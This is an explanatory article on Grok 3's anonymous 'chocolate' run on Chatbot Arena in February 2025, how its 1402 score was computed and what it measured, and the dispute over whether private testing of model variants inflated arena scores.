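# Grok 3's anonymous "chocolate" test, its 1402 Chatbot Arena score and the dispute over xAI's AIME chart (February 2025)

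## What xAI tested, launched and claimed

Grok 3 is a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, launched it on the evening of 17 February 2025, US time. For at least nine days before the launch, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, had been comparing an early version with rival models without knowing who made it, because the site showed it only as "chocolate". Their votes put it first with a score of 1402, and the site's operators announced that it was the first model to pass 1400. xAI also published results on a school mathematics exam, the AIME, and within days staff at its rival OpenAI accused xAI of charting them misleadingly.

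### An exam and a vote

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that people can compare models on the same work. Most benchmarks have an answer key. Benchmarks become less reliable as they age, because questions that have been online for a while tend to end up in the text used to train models. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model score well from memory.

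The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a US competition for school students who have done well in an earlier round. A paper has fifteen problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The exam suits model testing because a program can mark it, a lucky guess is unlikely, and the problems are new each year. xAI pointed out in its launch post of 19 February, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), that the 2025 exam had come out only seven days earlier, which left little time for the problems to enter the training data. But the exam is short, so one more right answer on a single paper moves the score by nearly seven percentage points.

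Exams like this favour reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, where an ordinary model starts answering at once. The training consists largely of letting the model attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. xAI called its reasoning version Grok 3 (Think), and users switched it on with a "Think" button. The company said it worked on a problem for anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes and backtracked when it found a mistake. The difference could show up even on very simple questions. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Grok 3 shortly before the launch, it answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but it got this right with Think switched on.

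Chatbot Arena scores models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. The site began in May 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and LMArena, the organisation that ran it in 2025, has since renamed itself Arena. In each "battle", a visitor types in a prompt, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie. According to LMArena, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It computes each model's score from all the votes. People usually call this score "Elo", after the chess rating, but the leaderboard uses a related method, the Bradley–Terry model.

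LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* justifies this design as a way to avoid contamination, since real people keep bringing new prompts and there is no fixed set of questions to memorise. But a vote records which answer somebody preferred, and that person may have been unable to check whether it was correct. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the site the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation", a roughly accurate description that he doesn't mean entirely as an insult.

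Companies can also enter unreleased models. LMSYS (2024), as LMArena was then called, had rules for this by March 2024. The site adds the model under an anonymous label and keeps it there until its rating settles. According to a later version of the policy, LMArena then privately gives the company the rating and a sample of the votes, and takes the model down. A visitor who votes on such a model learns only its codename afterwards.

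LMArena presents anonymous testing as a preview for its community and a source of early feedback. A company can learn how strangers rate its model against competitors before it commits to a launch, and without a bad result becoming public. The public leaderboard includes only models that the public can use, so "chocolate" could collect votes in early February but could not appear in the ranking until xAI released Grok 3.

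### Chocolate before the launch

Users had noticed chocolate by 8 February, when TestingCatalog, a site that follows unreleased AI features, posted that it had never seen anything like it on the arena. The site was reacting partly to a malfunction. At one point the model began answering everything in SVG, a code format for drawings, and when the tester asked for text, it produced a picture containing the text. The model also drew well, adding parts to a robot step by step and changing the colour of its eyes on request without altering the rest.

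Users immediately began guessing whose model it was. Another strong, unexplained model, "kiwi", had appeared about a week earlier, and a popular theory held that the two were Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini. Musk had been sharing material that reportedly came from Grok 3, and users compared it with the arena responses. Others guessed OpenAI's o3 or Opus 3.5, a model they expected from Anthropic. One user reported on 9 February that the model kept identifying itself as Anthropic's Claude, but this is weak evidence because language models pick up such statements from their training text. The popular theory was correct about chocolate, so some of the people voting in the second week of February had a fair idea of whose model they might be looking at, despite the anonymous label.

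xAI was meanwhile strict about the name. Also on 8 February Benjamin De Kraker, who worked in the company's human data team, posted his personal ranking of models for writing code. He put three OpenAI models roughly level at the top and "Grok 3 (expected, tbd)" just under them. Four days later he announced his resignation. By his account, which Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* reproduces, xAI had told him to delete the post or lose his job, because the mention of Grok 3 was confidential. De Kraker found this absurd, since xAI had already acknowledged the model. Futurism's *Poster's Paradise* adds that Musk himself had announced it on X, the social network he owns, more than a month before. De Kraker suspected that the real trouble was the ranking, though he went no further than "maybe" and "probably". Musk commented: "That's weird."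 Both reports rest on De Kraker's telling, so the motive remains a guess.

Musk publicly promoted Grok 3 four days before its launch. On 13 February, by video link to a conference in Dubai, he called it "scary smart" and said that it outperformed everything released so far, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Says xAI's 'Scary Smart' Next Model Chatbot Coming in Weeks* (2025).

### The launch, and who claimed what

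Musk set the launch for 8 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 February, according to *Grok 3 Launches Today* (Shein, 2025). It was already Tuesday in Europe, so some accounts date the event to the 18th. Musk and three engineers presented Grok 3 in a livestream on X that lasted about an hour. They showed charts in which it outscored Google's Gemini, DeepSeek's V3, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o in mathematics, science and coding. CBS News' *Musk launches Grok 3 AI chatbot. Here's what to know* cautioned that nobody had independently verified the claims.

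None of those four rivals was a reasoning model. Duffy wrote in *Elon Musk debuts Grok 3*, a CNN report, that it was unclear how Grok 3 compared with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. That is a harder comparison, and it became the subject of the AIME dispute.

Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reported that Musk called Grok 3 "kind of a beta" and advised anyone who wanted something more polished to "perhaps wait a week". The reasoning version was still in training.

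Three statements from these days have since run together, and they had different authors.

On 18 February, LMArena announced on X that chocolate was an early version of Grok 3 and called it the "first-ever model to break 1400 score". The post put it first "across all categories", meaning the separate rankings that the site keeps for coding, mathematics and other kinds of prompt. The Latin Times reproduced the post but wrongly told its readers that Grok 3 had taken the top spot within hours of going onto the site. Visitors had been voting on chocolate since at least 8 February, and only the disclosure of its identity came within hours. According to HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, xAI also claimed a new record score on the arena during the livestream.

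xAI's written claim was narrower. In the post of 19 February the company gave "an Elo score of 1402 in the Chatbot Arena" and wrote that an early version, under the codename chocolate, had topped the leaderboard and beaten all competitors in every category. It did not write that Grok 3 was the first model above 1400, nor that it was the smartest in the world. The strongest phrase it used about the model as a whole was "our most advanced model yet".

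The phrase "world's smartest AI" came from advertising. Musk was calling Grok 3 the "smartest AI on Earth" before the launch, when LMArena had not yet published a score. On 18 February Grok's account on X announced it as "the world's smartest AI", in a post that Wccftech reprinted, and xAI's own account used nearly the same words when it opened the model to non-paying users. Of the three statements, this is the only one with no test attached. LMArena could check its leaderboard to see whether any model had scored above 1400, but no leaderboard ranks models by how smart they are, and first place in a popularity vote is at most one piece of evidence for the claim.

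According to The Irish Times' *Musk debuts Grok-3 AI chatbot to rival OpenAI, DeepSeek* (2025), Musk said on the livestream that Grok 3 had "more than 10 times" the computing power of its predecessor, Grok 2. In its written post two days later, xAI claimed ten times the compute "of previous state-of-the-art models". This second claim is a good deal bolder, because Grok 2 was hardly state of the art by then.

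The post of 19 February indicates that the 1402 Arena score and the AIME result probably belong to different versions of the model. xAI mentions chocolate when discussing Grok 3 with reasoning turned off. The AIME result, 93.3% on the 2025 exam, belongs to Grok 3 (Think) under a setting xAI labelled "cons@64", in which the model answers each problem 64 times and only its most common answer is marked. xAI also said that both Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini were "still in training". The Arena votes went to an early snapshot, so subscribers who opened the app that week may well have been using a somewhat different model.

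### The first outside judgements

Some of the early praise came from people with a stake. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, called Grok 3 the "new best model in the world" and cited its big lead on Chatbot Arena. In the same post, he looked forward to "more partnership" with xAI on the next model.

Karpathy's verdict carried more weight because he published his test questions with it. He had been a founding member of OpenAI and then director of AI at Tesla, which Musk runs. xAI gave him early access to Grok 3, and after using it for about two hours, he placed Grok 3 with Think "somewhere around the state of the art territory" of OpenAI's strongest models, naming o1-pro, and slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*, considered Karpathy's review the most detailed analysis available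 that day.

Karpathy's results were mixed. Grok 3 with Think worked out roughly how much computation had gone into training GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, from the paper describing it, which o1-pro failed to do. It solved several tic-tac-toe boards but produced nonsense when asked to invent tricky ones, as did o1-pro. Karpathy called his testing a "quick vibe check" and asked readers to wait for proper evaluations. His finding supports "level with the best" but not "smartest". It also concerns the reasoning version, so it cannot confirm what the arena's voters had seen in chocolate.

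Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes about AI, took Grok 3's arena lead as a sign that the base model was very solid and that training with more computing power still improved models. He saw major gains from scaling up fast but no massive breakthrough in approach, and thought the model was "right at expectations". He noted that full testing would have to wait for an API, the interface that lets outside programmers run a model on thousands of questions. xAI promised one "in the coming weeks".

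The more sceptical reviewers repeatedly noted that Grok 3 launched without an API or a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what the risks are. xAI published only a handful of benchmarks, which it had chosen itself. Critics quoted by Wccftech asked why it had left out FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, three tests that were much harder for the models of the time. xAI may have hurried because OpenAI was about to release GPT-4.5 and the full o3, and a month later Grok 3 might not have reached first place on the arena. Some reviewers inferred this from the timing, but even they found Grok 3 better than they had expected from xAI.

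Within the week, the Columbia Journalism Review gave Grok 3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked for the publisher, date and web address of each. Grok 3 identified the right article 21% of the time and got everything right in five of the 200 cases. It never declined to answer, and 102 of its links led to error pages. Finding sources is a narrow skill, and a model can be bad at it but excellent at mathematics. But xAI was also advertising Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking", and Arena visitors choosing between two confident answers would seldom have clicked the links.

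People also bet on the ranking through Polymarket, a site where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. It ran monthly markets on which company would have the "top AI model", defined as the one with the highest arena score. Mousterou (2025) recorded that on 3 January the odds for the end of that month were 83% for Google's Gemini and 1% for Grok. Under the terms preserved in Orrery's *Will xAI have the top AI model on February 28?*, the February market would be settled by the leaderboard at noon Eastern time on the 28th, with the "style control" option unchecked. A tie would go to the company that came first in the alphabet, so xAI had to score higher than Google. The xAI contract drew $1.3 million in trades and paid out.

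## How the 1402 score was computed and what it measured

The figure that those traders bet on is an estimate of how often people would prefer one model's answers to another's. LMArena gets it from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula gives each competitor a single number for its strength, written ξ here, and makes the chance of a win depend only on the difference between two strengths:

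P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. As A's strength increases relative to B's, the exponential term shrinks and A's chance of winning approaches 100%.

### From votes to a score

LMArena's program estimates the models' strengths by finding the set that would make the recorded votes most probable. If there were only two models and A won 60 of 100 battles, the best-fitting strengths would be those that give A a 60% chance of winning. With dozens of models, one set of strengths has to fit all the pairs at once, so chocolate's score also depended on how its opponents had done against other models.

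The fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. The site deliberately serves closely matched pairs more often because their results are the most uncertain. To stop these pairs from dominating the fit, the founders' method, set out in the paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), gives each battle less weight the more often the site serves that pair.

The strengths that come out are small numbers around zero. To make them look familiar, LMArena multiplies them by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant. With R for the rescaled score, the same formula becomes:

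P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Elo formula used in chess, and the site used Elo ratings until December 2023. An Elo rating changes after every game, by an amount that depends on how far the result differed from the prediction. Recent games therefore count for more, and the same games in a different order would give a different rating. This suits chess, because players improve and their ratings can be updated without recomputing everyone's history. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post announcing the switch to Bradley–Terry, explained that the ratings had fluctuated a good deal and that neither reason for using Elo applied to the arena. LMSYS had the complete record of battles, and most of the models did not change. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together and ignores their order. Calling the result "Elo" is imprecise but understandable, because a gap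 of a given size predicts the same win rate under either method.

### Why 1400 is an arbitrary line

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score would not change its predictions. According to LMArena (2025), it therefore sets the scale by holding Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 1114. If that anchor was already in place in February, a score of 1402 meant that voters would be expected to prefer chocolate to Mixtral in about 84% of battles.

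If LMArena had set Mixtral, the anchor for its scale, 20 points higher, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking would have scored 1405 before Grok 3 appeared, and Google would have had the first model above 1400. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking code, includes a basic example without the anchor. In it, a later version of Grok 3 scores 1071 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124. On the public board in June 2025, the best entries from xAI and Google scored 1422 and 1477. Those scores are some 350 points higher, but the gap between the companies is nearly the same, at 55 points instead of 53.

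Some model was also bound to be the first above 1400, because the top scores on Arena kept rising. In the full leaderboard history that Arena has since published, the average score of the top five models rises from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500.

### The launch figures and their margins

Singh (2025), in *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena*, took the launch figures from LMArena's posts on X. Chocolate had 1402 points from 7,829 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of plus 7 and minus 6. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came next with 1385, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o had 1377. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reportedly stood at 1353. Put through the formula, the gaps look like this:

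| Rival | Arena score | Grok 3's lead | Grok 3's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1385 | 17 | 52.4% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1377 | 25 | 53.6% |
| o1 | 1353 | 49 | 57.0% |

These percentages count a tie as half a win. Chocolate's expected result against Google's model was equivalent to about 52 wins in 100 battles, so a visitor who compared the two twenty times would have had little chance of noticing which was better. Chocolate would have lost the equivalent of more than four battles in ten even against o1.

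LMArena calculated the confidence interval at the time by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew a new sample from the recorded votes, in which some votes appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the scores each time. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which votes happened to come in. Chocolate's interval ran from 1396 to 1409, so the data were compatible with a score slightly below 1400. On a rough calculation, its score would have fallen below 1400 if a little over twenty of its wins had been losses. LMArena's announcement was right about the published score, but the evidence that the model's underlying score exceeded 1400 was fairly weak.

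The evidence for first place was stronger. The lower end of chocolate's interval, 1396, is well above Gemini's 1385, and closing the gap would have taken nearly 200 changed votes. Singh does not give the margin on Gemini's score, but it would have had to reach 11 points for the two intervals to touch. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so one that wide would imply only about 3,000 votes for Gemini, a version that Google had dated 21 January. In Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the arena's table from 25 June, entries with 12,000 to 14,000 votes had margins of four to six points. So chocolate's lead was probably larger than chance would explain.

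The margins also determined the official ranks. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. In the June table, xAI's entry scored 1422, with an interval reaching up to 1426. Only two models had intervals entirely above that, so it ranked third, tied with three models that had higher scores. Several models can also tie for first, so rank 1 meant only that no rival was clearly better than chocolate. The stronger claim that chocolate was alone at the top depends on the intervals not overlapping.

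A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the votes, but not for changes in the model. When LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4 in 2023, they scored 1201 and 1152, although OpenAI had automatically moved its customers from one to the other. LMSYS was not sure why the scores differed, and thought that changes in the voters or their prompts might have contributed. Still, the 49-point gap is nearly three times chocolate's lead over Gemini, which is a good reason not to assume that the 1402 score also applied to the Grok 3 that subscribers were using.

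### What wins votes

The interval also doesn't account for any bias that the voters share. The best-documented one favours long, well-formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to measure it by adding "style" to the Bradley–Terry fit alongside the models. For each battle, it divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, so that 20 extra words would count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. It did the same for headings, bold text and lists. The fit then estimated how much each feature helped to win votes, and gave every model a score with that effect removed.

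Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features are in standard deviations, as is usual in such a fit, and two answers were otherwise equal, one that was longer by one standard deviation, relative to their combined length, would win about 56% of the time. That equals a gap of about 43 arena points, two and a half times the lead that put chocolate first.

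The correction moved some models a long way. xAI's Grok 2 fell from second to fifth and Grok 2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Grok 3, however, also led LMArena's style-controlled ranking at launch, so length and formatting alone cannot account for its first place. This is probably the best single piece of arena evidence in its favour.

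Style control, however, corrects only for the features someone chose to count. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS pointed out that its analysis was observational and that longer answers may actually be better, for instance when a model writes out its reasoning on a hard question. The result also did not hold for later versions of Grok 3. In the June 2025 table, xAI's entry ranked third without style control but seventh with it.

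The score also depends on what visitors ask. In LMArena's data from mid-2025, about a third of the prompts counted as hard, and slightly more than half were in English. When the site later identified expert-level prompts, only 5.5% qualified. The overall score is an average over this mixture, so a model can gain much more from handling everyday requests pleasantly than from being right about a specialist subject such as organic chemistry. The separate rankings for coding, mathematics and other categories partly address this, and LMArena put Grok 3 first in those too.

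They cannot deal with voters who are unable to check an answer, such as a visitor who asks for a difficult proof. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji planted flaws in machine-written answers and had crowd workers and experts compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Chiang and colleagues, however, found that arena votes agreed well with those of expert raters. The two findings are compatible because experts can also favor polished answers, especially if they don't look things up.

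The arena's method still has strengths. Brand loyalty should have little influence on a blind vote, and the steady supply of new prompts limits contamination. Chiang and colleagues also point out that many things people want from a chatbot have no correct answer to grade against.

The arena was also right to ask voters for a comparison instead of a grade. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even among voters who had been there all along, so people were getting harder to please. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. An arena lead therefore seems to reflect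 a fairly stable preference.

### How long the record lasted

Chocolate's record lasted about two weeks. In early March 2025 a newer version of Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 both passed 1402, and later that month Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them. By 25 June the top score was 1477. On the leaderboard dated 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led 427 models with 1527.

Taken at face value, the 125-point gap between Carbon and chocolate would give Carbon a 67% win rate in head-to-head votes. But holding Mixtral at 1114 fixes only Mixtral's score. The voters, the prompts and the rules for counting votes have all changed, and several of those changes are large compared with a 17-point lead.

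On 27 May 2025 the site launched a new interface that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then join, and both receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in the mid-2025 data came from these later rounds. LMArena found that including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. In July LMArena strengthened two filters. One discards surplus copies of very common prompts, which account for about 10% of votes, and the other removes prompts in which users ask a model who it is. LMArena also changed how it weights battles that month, which widened the confidence intervals.

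Style control seems to have become the standard setting for ordinary chat during the same summer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) does not say this directly, but its entry for 26 August 2025 presents scoring without style control as an exception for the search leaderboard. If so, current scores measure something slightly different from chocolate's 1402, which was computed without it. In September 2025 the site began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model had collected its votes anonymously before release. Chocolate's score would presumably carry that label today.

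Since May 2026 the leaderboard has included battles that the site inserts into one-to-one chats with a model. These battles have longer and harder prompts and never end in a tie. Because a tie counts as half a win for each side, having fewer ties would tend to widen the score gaps between models even if voters' preferences stayed the same. Arena also found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and it now corrects for that.

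Arena has also changed how it ranks models. Under the old rule, models with overlapping intervals could share a place. Arena now gives every model its own place by score and shows the uncertainty separately, as the range of places the model could occupy.

Scores can also fall slightly after a model's debut. The Chinese news report *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) gives first scores of 1525 for Gemini 4 Argon and 1509 for Claude Opus 5.5. By 22 November, they had fallen to 1520 and 1507.

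Comparing models within a single table avoids most of these problems. The newer Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 had both passed 1402 in March 2025, but in the table of 22 November 2026 GPT-4.5 is 96th and the newer Grok 3 is 158th, close to o1 at 168th. Style control is probably part of the reason, given how xAI's models had fared under it before, but newer votes and other changes in method may also have contributed.

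## Whether anonymous testing inflated the score

The confidence interval around chocolate's 1402 accounts for random variation in the votes, but it is valid only if LMArena would have published the score whatever it was. That wasn't the case for an anonymous model, because the site's rules let xAI see the score before deciding whether to release that version. If a company tests several versions and releases the top scorer, its published score will be too high on average.

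### What the rules allowed

Under the rules of LMSYS (2024), a company could withdraw an anonymous model before its rating had settled. If the company released the model during the test instead, the site followed its procedure for public models and eventually published a score. Grok 3 presumably took this second route. LMArena announced the 1402 score within a day of the launch, so nearly all of the 7,829 votes must have come from the anonymous phase. According to *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's reply to critics from spring 2025, the site counted votes from the beginning of testing and needed only 2,000 of them. So the votes that could have persuaded xAI to release chocolate also produced its official score.

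LMSYS set no limit on how many versions of a model a company could test, and did not mention that a company might test several. LMArena has since explained on its help page that companies "test many variations to find the best one", and that a codenamed model gets a public score only if it also meets the company's own criteria for release.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company enters four copies of the same model, which has a true score of 1400. Because of luck in the votes, the copies might score 1395, 1399, 1402 and 1404. If the company releases the one that scored 1404, the leaderboard will show that score for a model that is no better than the other three. Each measurement was fair, but picking the highest one introduces an error.

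The expected excess is the standard error of one score multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of copies. The factor is 0.56 for two copies, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Chocolate's published interval implies a standard error of about 3.3 points, and with only 3,000 votes it would have been about 5.4. That gives the following excesses, in arena points:

| Identical variants | 3,000 votes each | 7,829 votes each |
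|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 12.1 | 7.5 |

But companies rarely test identical copies. If the variants' true scores differ, picking the best one raises the score much more, and most of that gain reflects a better model. With four variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner's score will on average be about 21 points above a typical variant's, and only about half a point of that will be luck. The published score is then nearly right for the released model. It is still a poor guide to the company's models in general, and a rival that entered only one candidate had no chance to pick the best of several.

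### The audit and LMArena's reply

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al.) argued that private testing had distorted the leaderboard. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper. Eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the arena. The paper discloses this, and also that the study began with its authors' suspicion that the arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. That is a reason to check the paper's reasoning carefully, but LMArena did not dispute its central count.

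Singh and colleagues had records of about two million battles, but LMArena removes private tests from the data it releases. So between January and March 2025 they ran a program that took part in 5,864 battles on the site, about 150 a day, and asked each model who it was. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the program's votes did not affect the scores. Singh and colleagues matched 64 private models to ten providers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had ten and Amazon had seven. They acknowledge that the method is approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them.

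"The Leaderboard Illusion" accused LMArena of an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and reported finding no private models from academic labs. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said large labs submitted more because they developed more models. But in the same reply, it promised that a future policy would explicitly allow companies to test multiple variants. The 2024 policy had not done so, and a lab unaware of the option would have gained little from it.

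The size of the advantage was also disputed. In the version of the paper that LMArena criticized, a simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 variants. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that this simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model. It drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1200 and took the highest, so the result depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers had chosen. In their revision of May 2025, Singh and colleagues generated battles, fitted scores to them, and found a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. (A summary box in the revision still gives 100 points for ten, apparently left over from the earlier text.) This answers part of the objection, but the researchers still had to decide how much their simulated variants differed.

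LMArena ran its own simulation with identical variants, starting from real arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 for the same case, but their approximate formula overestimates the gain at this number of variants and ignores ties, which make votes less noisy. Correcting for both lowers their figure to about 12. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck can add to a score, but they disagree about variants that differ in quality, where LMArena argues that helping to select the best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

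That answer is partly reasonable, since a customer would rather have the best variant than a random one. But the "best" variant here is the one arena visitors liked most, and they reward length and formatting as well as substance. A company that uses arena scores to choose among near-equal candidates will tend to pick the one that suits those tastes.

Singh and colleagues also tested selection on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary. Chance gaps like this still allow selection bias, because a company could have published only the higher score and nobody looking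 at the leaderboard would have known about the other. The gap happens to equal chocolate's lead over Gemini, but chocolate's margin was only about a third as wide, so the experiment does not show that chocolate's lead was luck.

Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered strong final candidates, scored 1097 and 1059. Their intervals just overlap, but the 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that real differences between candidates can affect scores much more than noise does.

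Private tests also supply data, because a company that serves its own model to the arena receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To test the effect of such data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of arena data. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the gain cannot be read as a gain on the arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but some gain on the arena is plausible because ArenaHard results track arena rankings closely. Prompts from chocolate's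 own battles would have come too late to be used in training it. xAI could have used earlier prompts sent to Grok 2, though nothing shows that it did.

### What LMArena changed

LMArena first defended itself publicly by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, which it said stops companies from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing". Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that this defence skips over cherry-picking, since a company that uses the scores to choose which model to release will release the one with the highest score. He wanted any first-place model to have a footnote giving the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of those it did not release.

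LMArena made the changes it had promised. By mid-2025 it had added a sentence to its policy allowing all companies to test multiple variants, and from 15 June it kept a public list of models retired from battles. The "preliminary" label it introduced in September was broader than planned. LMArena had proposed marking a score as "provisional" only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, and removing the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. The actual label has no minimum number of models and is removed after "enough fresh votes" instead of a fixed number.

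New votes reduce the bias from luck because they play no part in the selection. The bias halves once a model has as many new votes as old ones. Grok 3's score of 1402 was published before this could happen.

LMArena did not adopt the two reforms that would have dealt with selection directly. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company can still withdraw an anonymous model and get the result privately, but it cannot stop a public model's test once it has begun. LMArena has not added Willison's footnote either, so a reader who sees the "preliminary" label cannot tell whether the company tested one variant or thirty.

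### How much selection could have added to 1402

No source shows that xAI chose chocolate from several variants because of its score, and there is little evidence of how many variants it tested. Singh and colleagues attribute one private model to xAI, "anonymous-test", which identified itself as Grok in 73 responses. It appeared most often in their data on 28 February, eleven days after the launch, so it was more likely a candidate for the next version than an alternative to chocolate.

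"The Leaderboard Illusion" does not include chocolate in its list of private models. The dates it gives for individual models jump from 4 to 17 February, so the program used to collect the data may have collected little or nothing while chocolate was being tested. The researchers also could not identify the makers of 14 codenamed models, including kiwi, which some users had taken for Grok 3 mini. If those users were right, xAI had two models on the site at about the same time, but the smaller one would have been a separate product, not a competing candidate for the Grok 3 name.

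A statement LMArena made to show that it had not neglected Cohere implies a higher number. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as "labs like xAI/OpenAI". That implies three or four for xAI by the end of April, some of them probably tested after the launch. Singh and colleagues had found only six of Cohere's, so they could easily have missed some of xAI's as well.

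Suppose xAI tested four identical variants before the launch, each with as many votes as chocolate, and released the top scorer. On average, luck would raise the winner's score by 3.4 points. Subtracting that from chocolate's 1402 would leave just under 1399, below the 1400 mark, but 3.4 points is only a fifth of its 17-point lead over Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. If xAI had instead chosen the winner after 3,000 votes each and let it collect the rest, the excess would be about two points. For luck alone to produce the whole lead, xAI would have had to test millions of identical variants.

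If the variants truly differed, with a standard deviation of 20 points in their true scores, choosing the best of four could account for the entire lead over Gemini. xAI's average candidate might then have been level with Google's model, though voters would still have preferred chocolate itself. Google, which had ten private variants in the same three months, may also have benefited from selection, which would have raised the 1385 that chocolate had to beat. Selection could easily explain why chocolate scored above 1400, but it probably doesn't explain first place unless xAI's candidates differed a good deal and Google's score wasn't raised in the same way.

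### Whether users got the model that voters had rated

Even an unbiased score misleads if the public never receives the model that earned it. This happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. In an announcement reproduced by Willison, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, advertised an arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", but the Maverick that people could download was a different model. The experimental version's score ranked second, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

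In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal. Meta had at least put "Experimental" in the tested version's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the arena did not specifically forbid customised models. The episode also weakens the defence that LMArena offered three weeks later, because LMArena had just published a score for a model that Meta had not released.

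The rules are now stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a public score shortly before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

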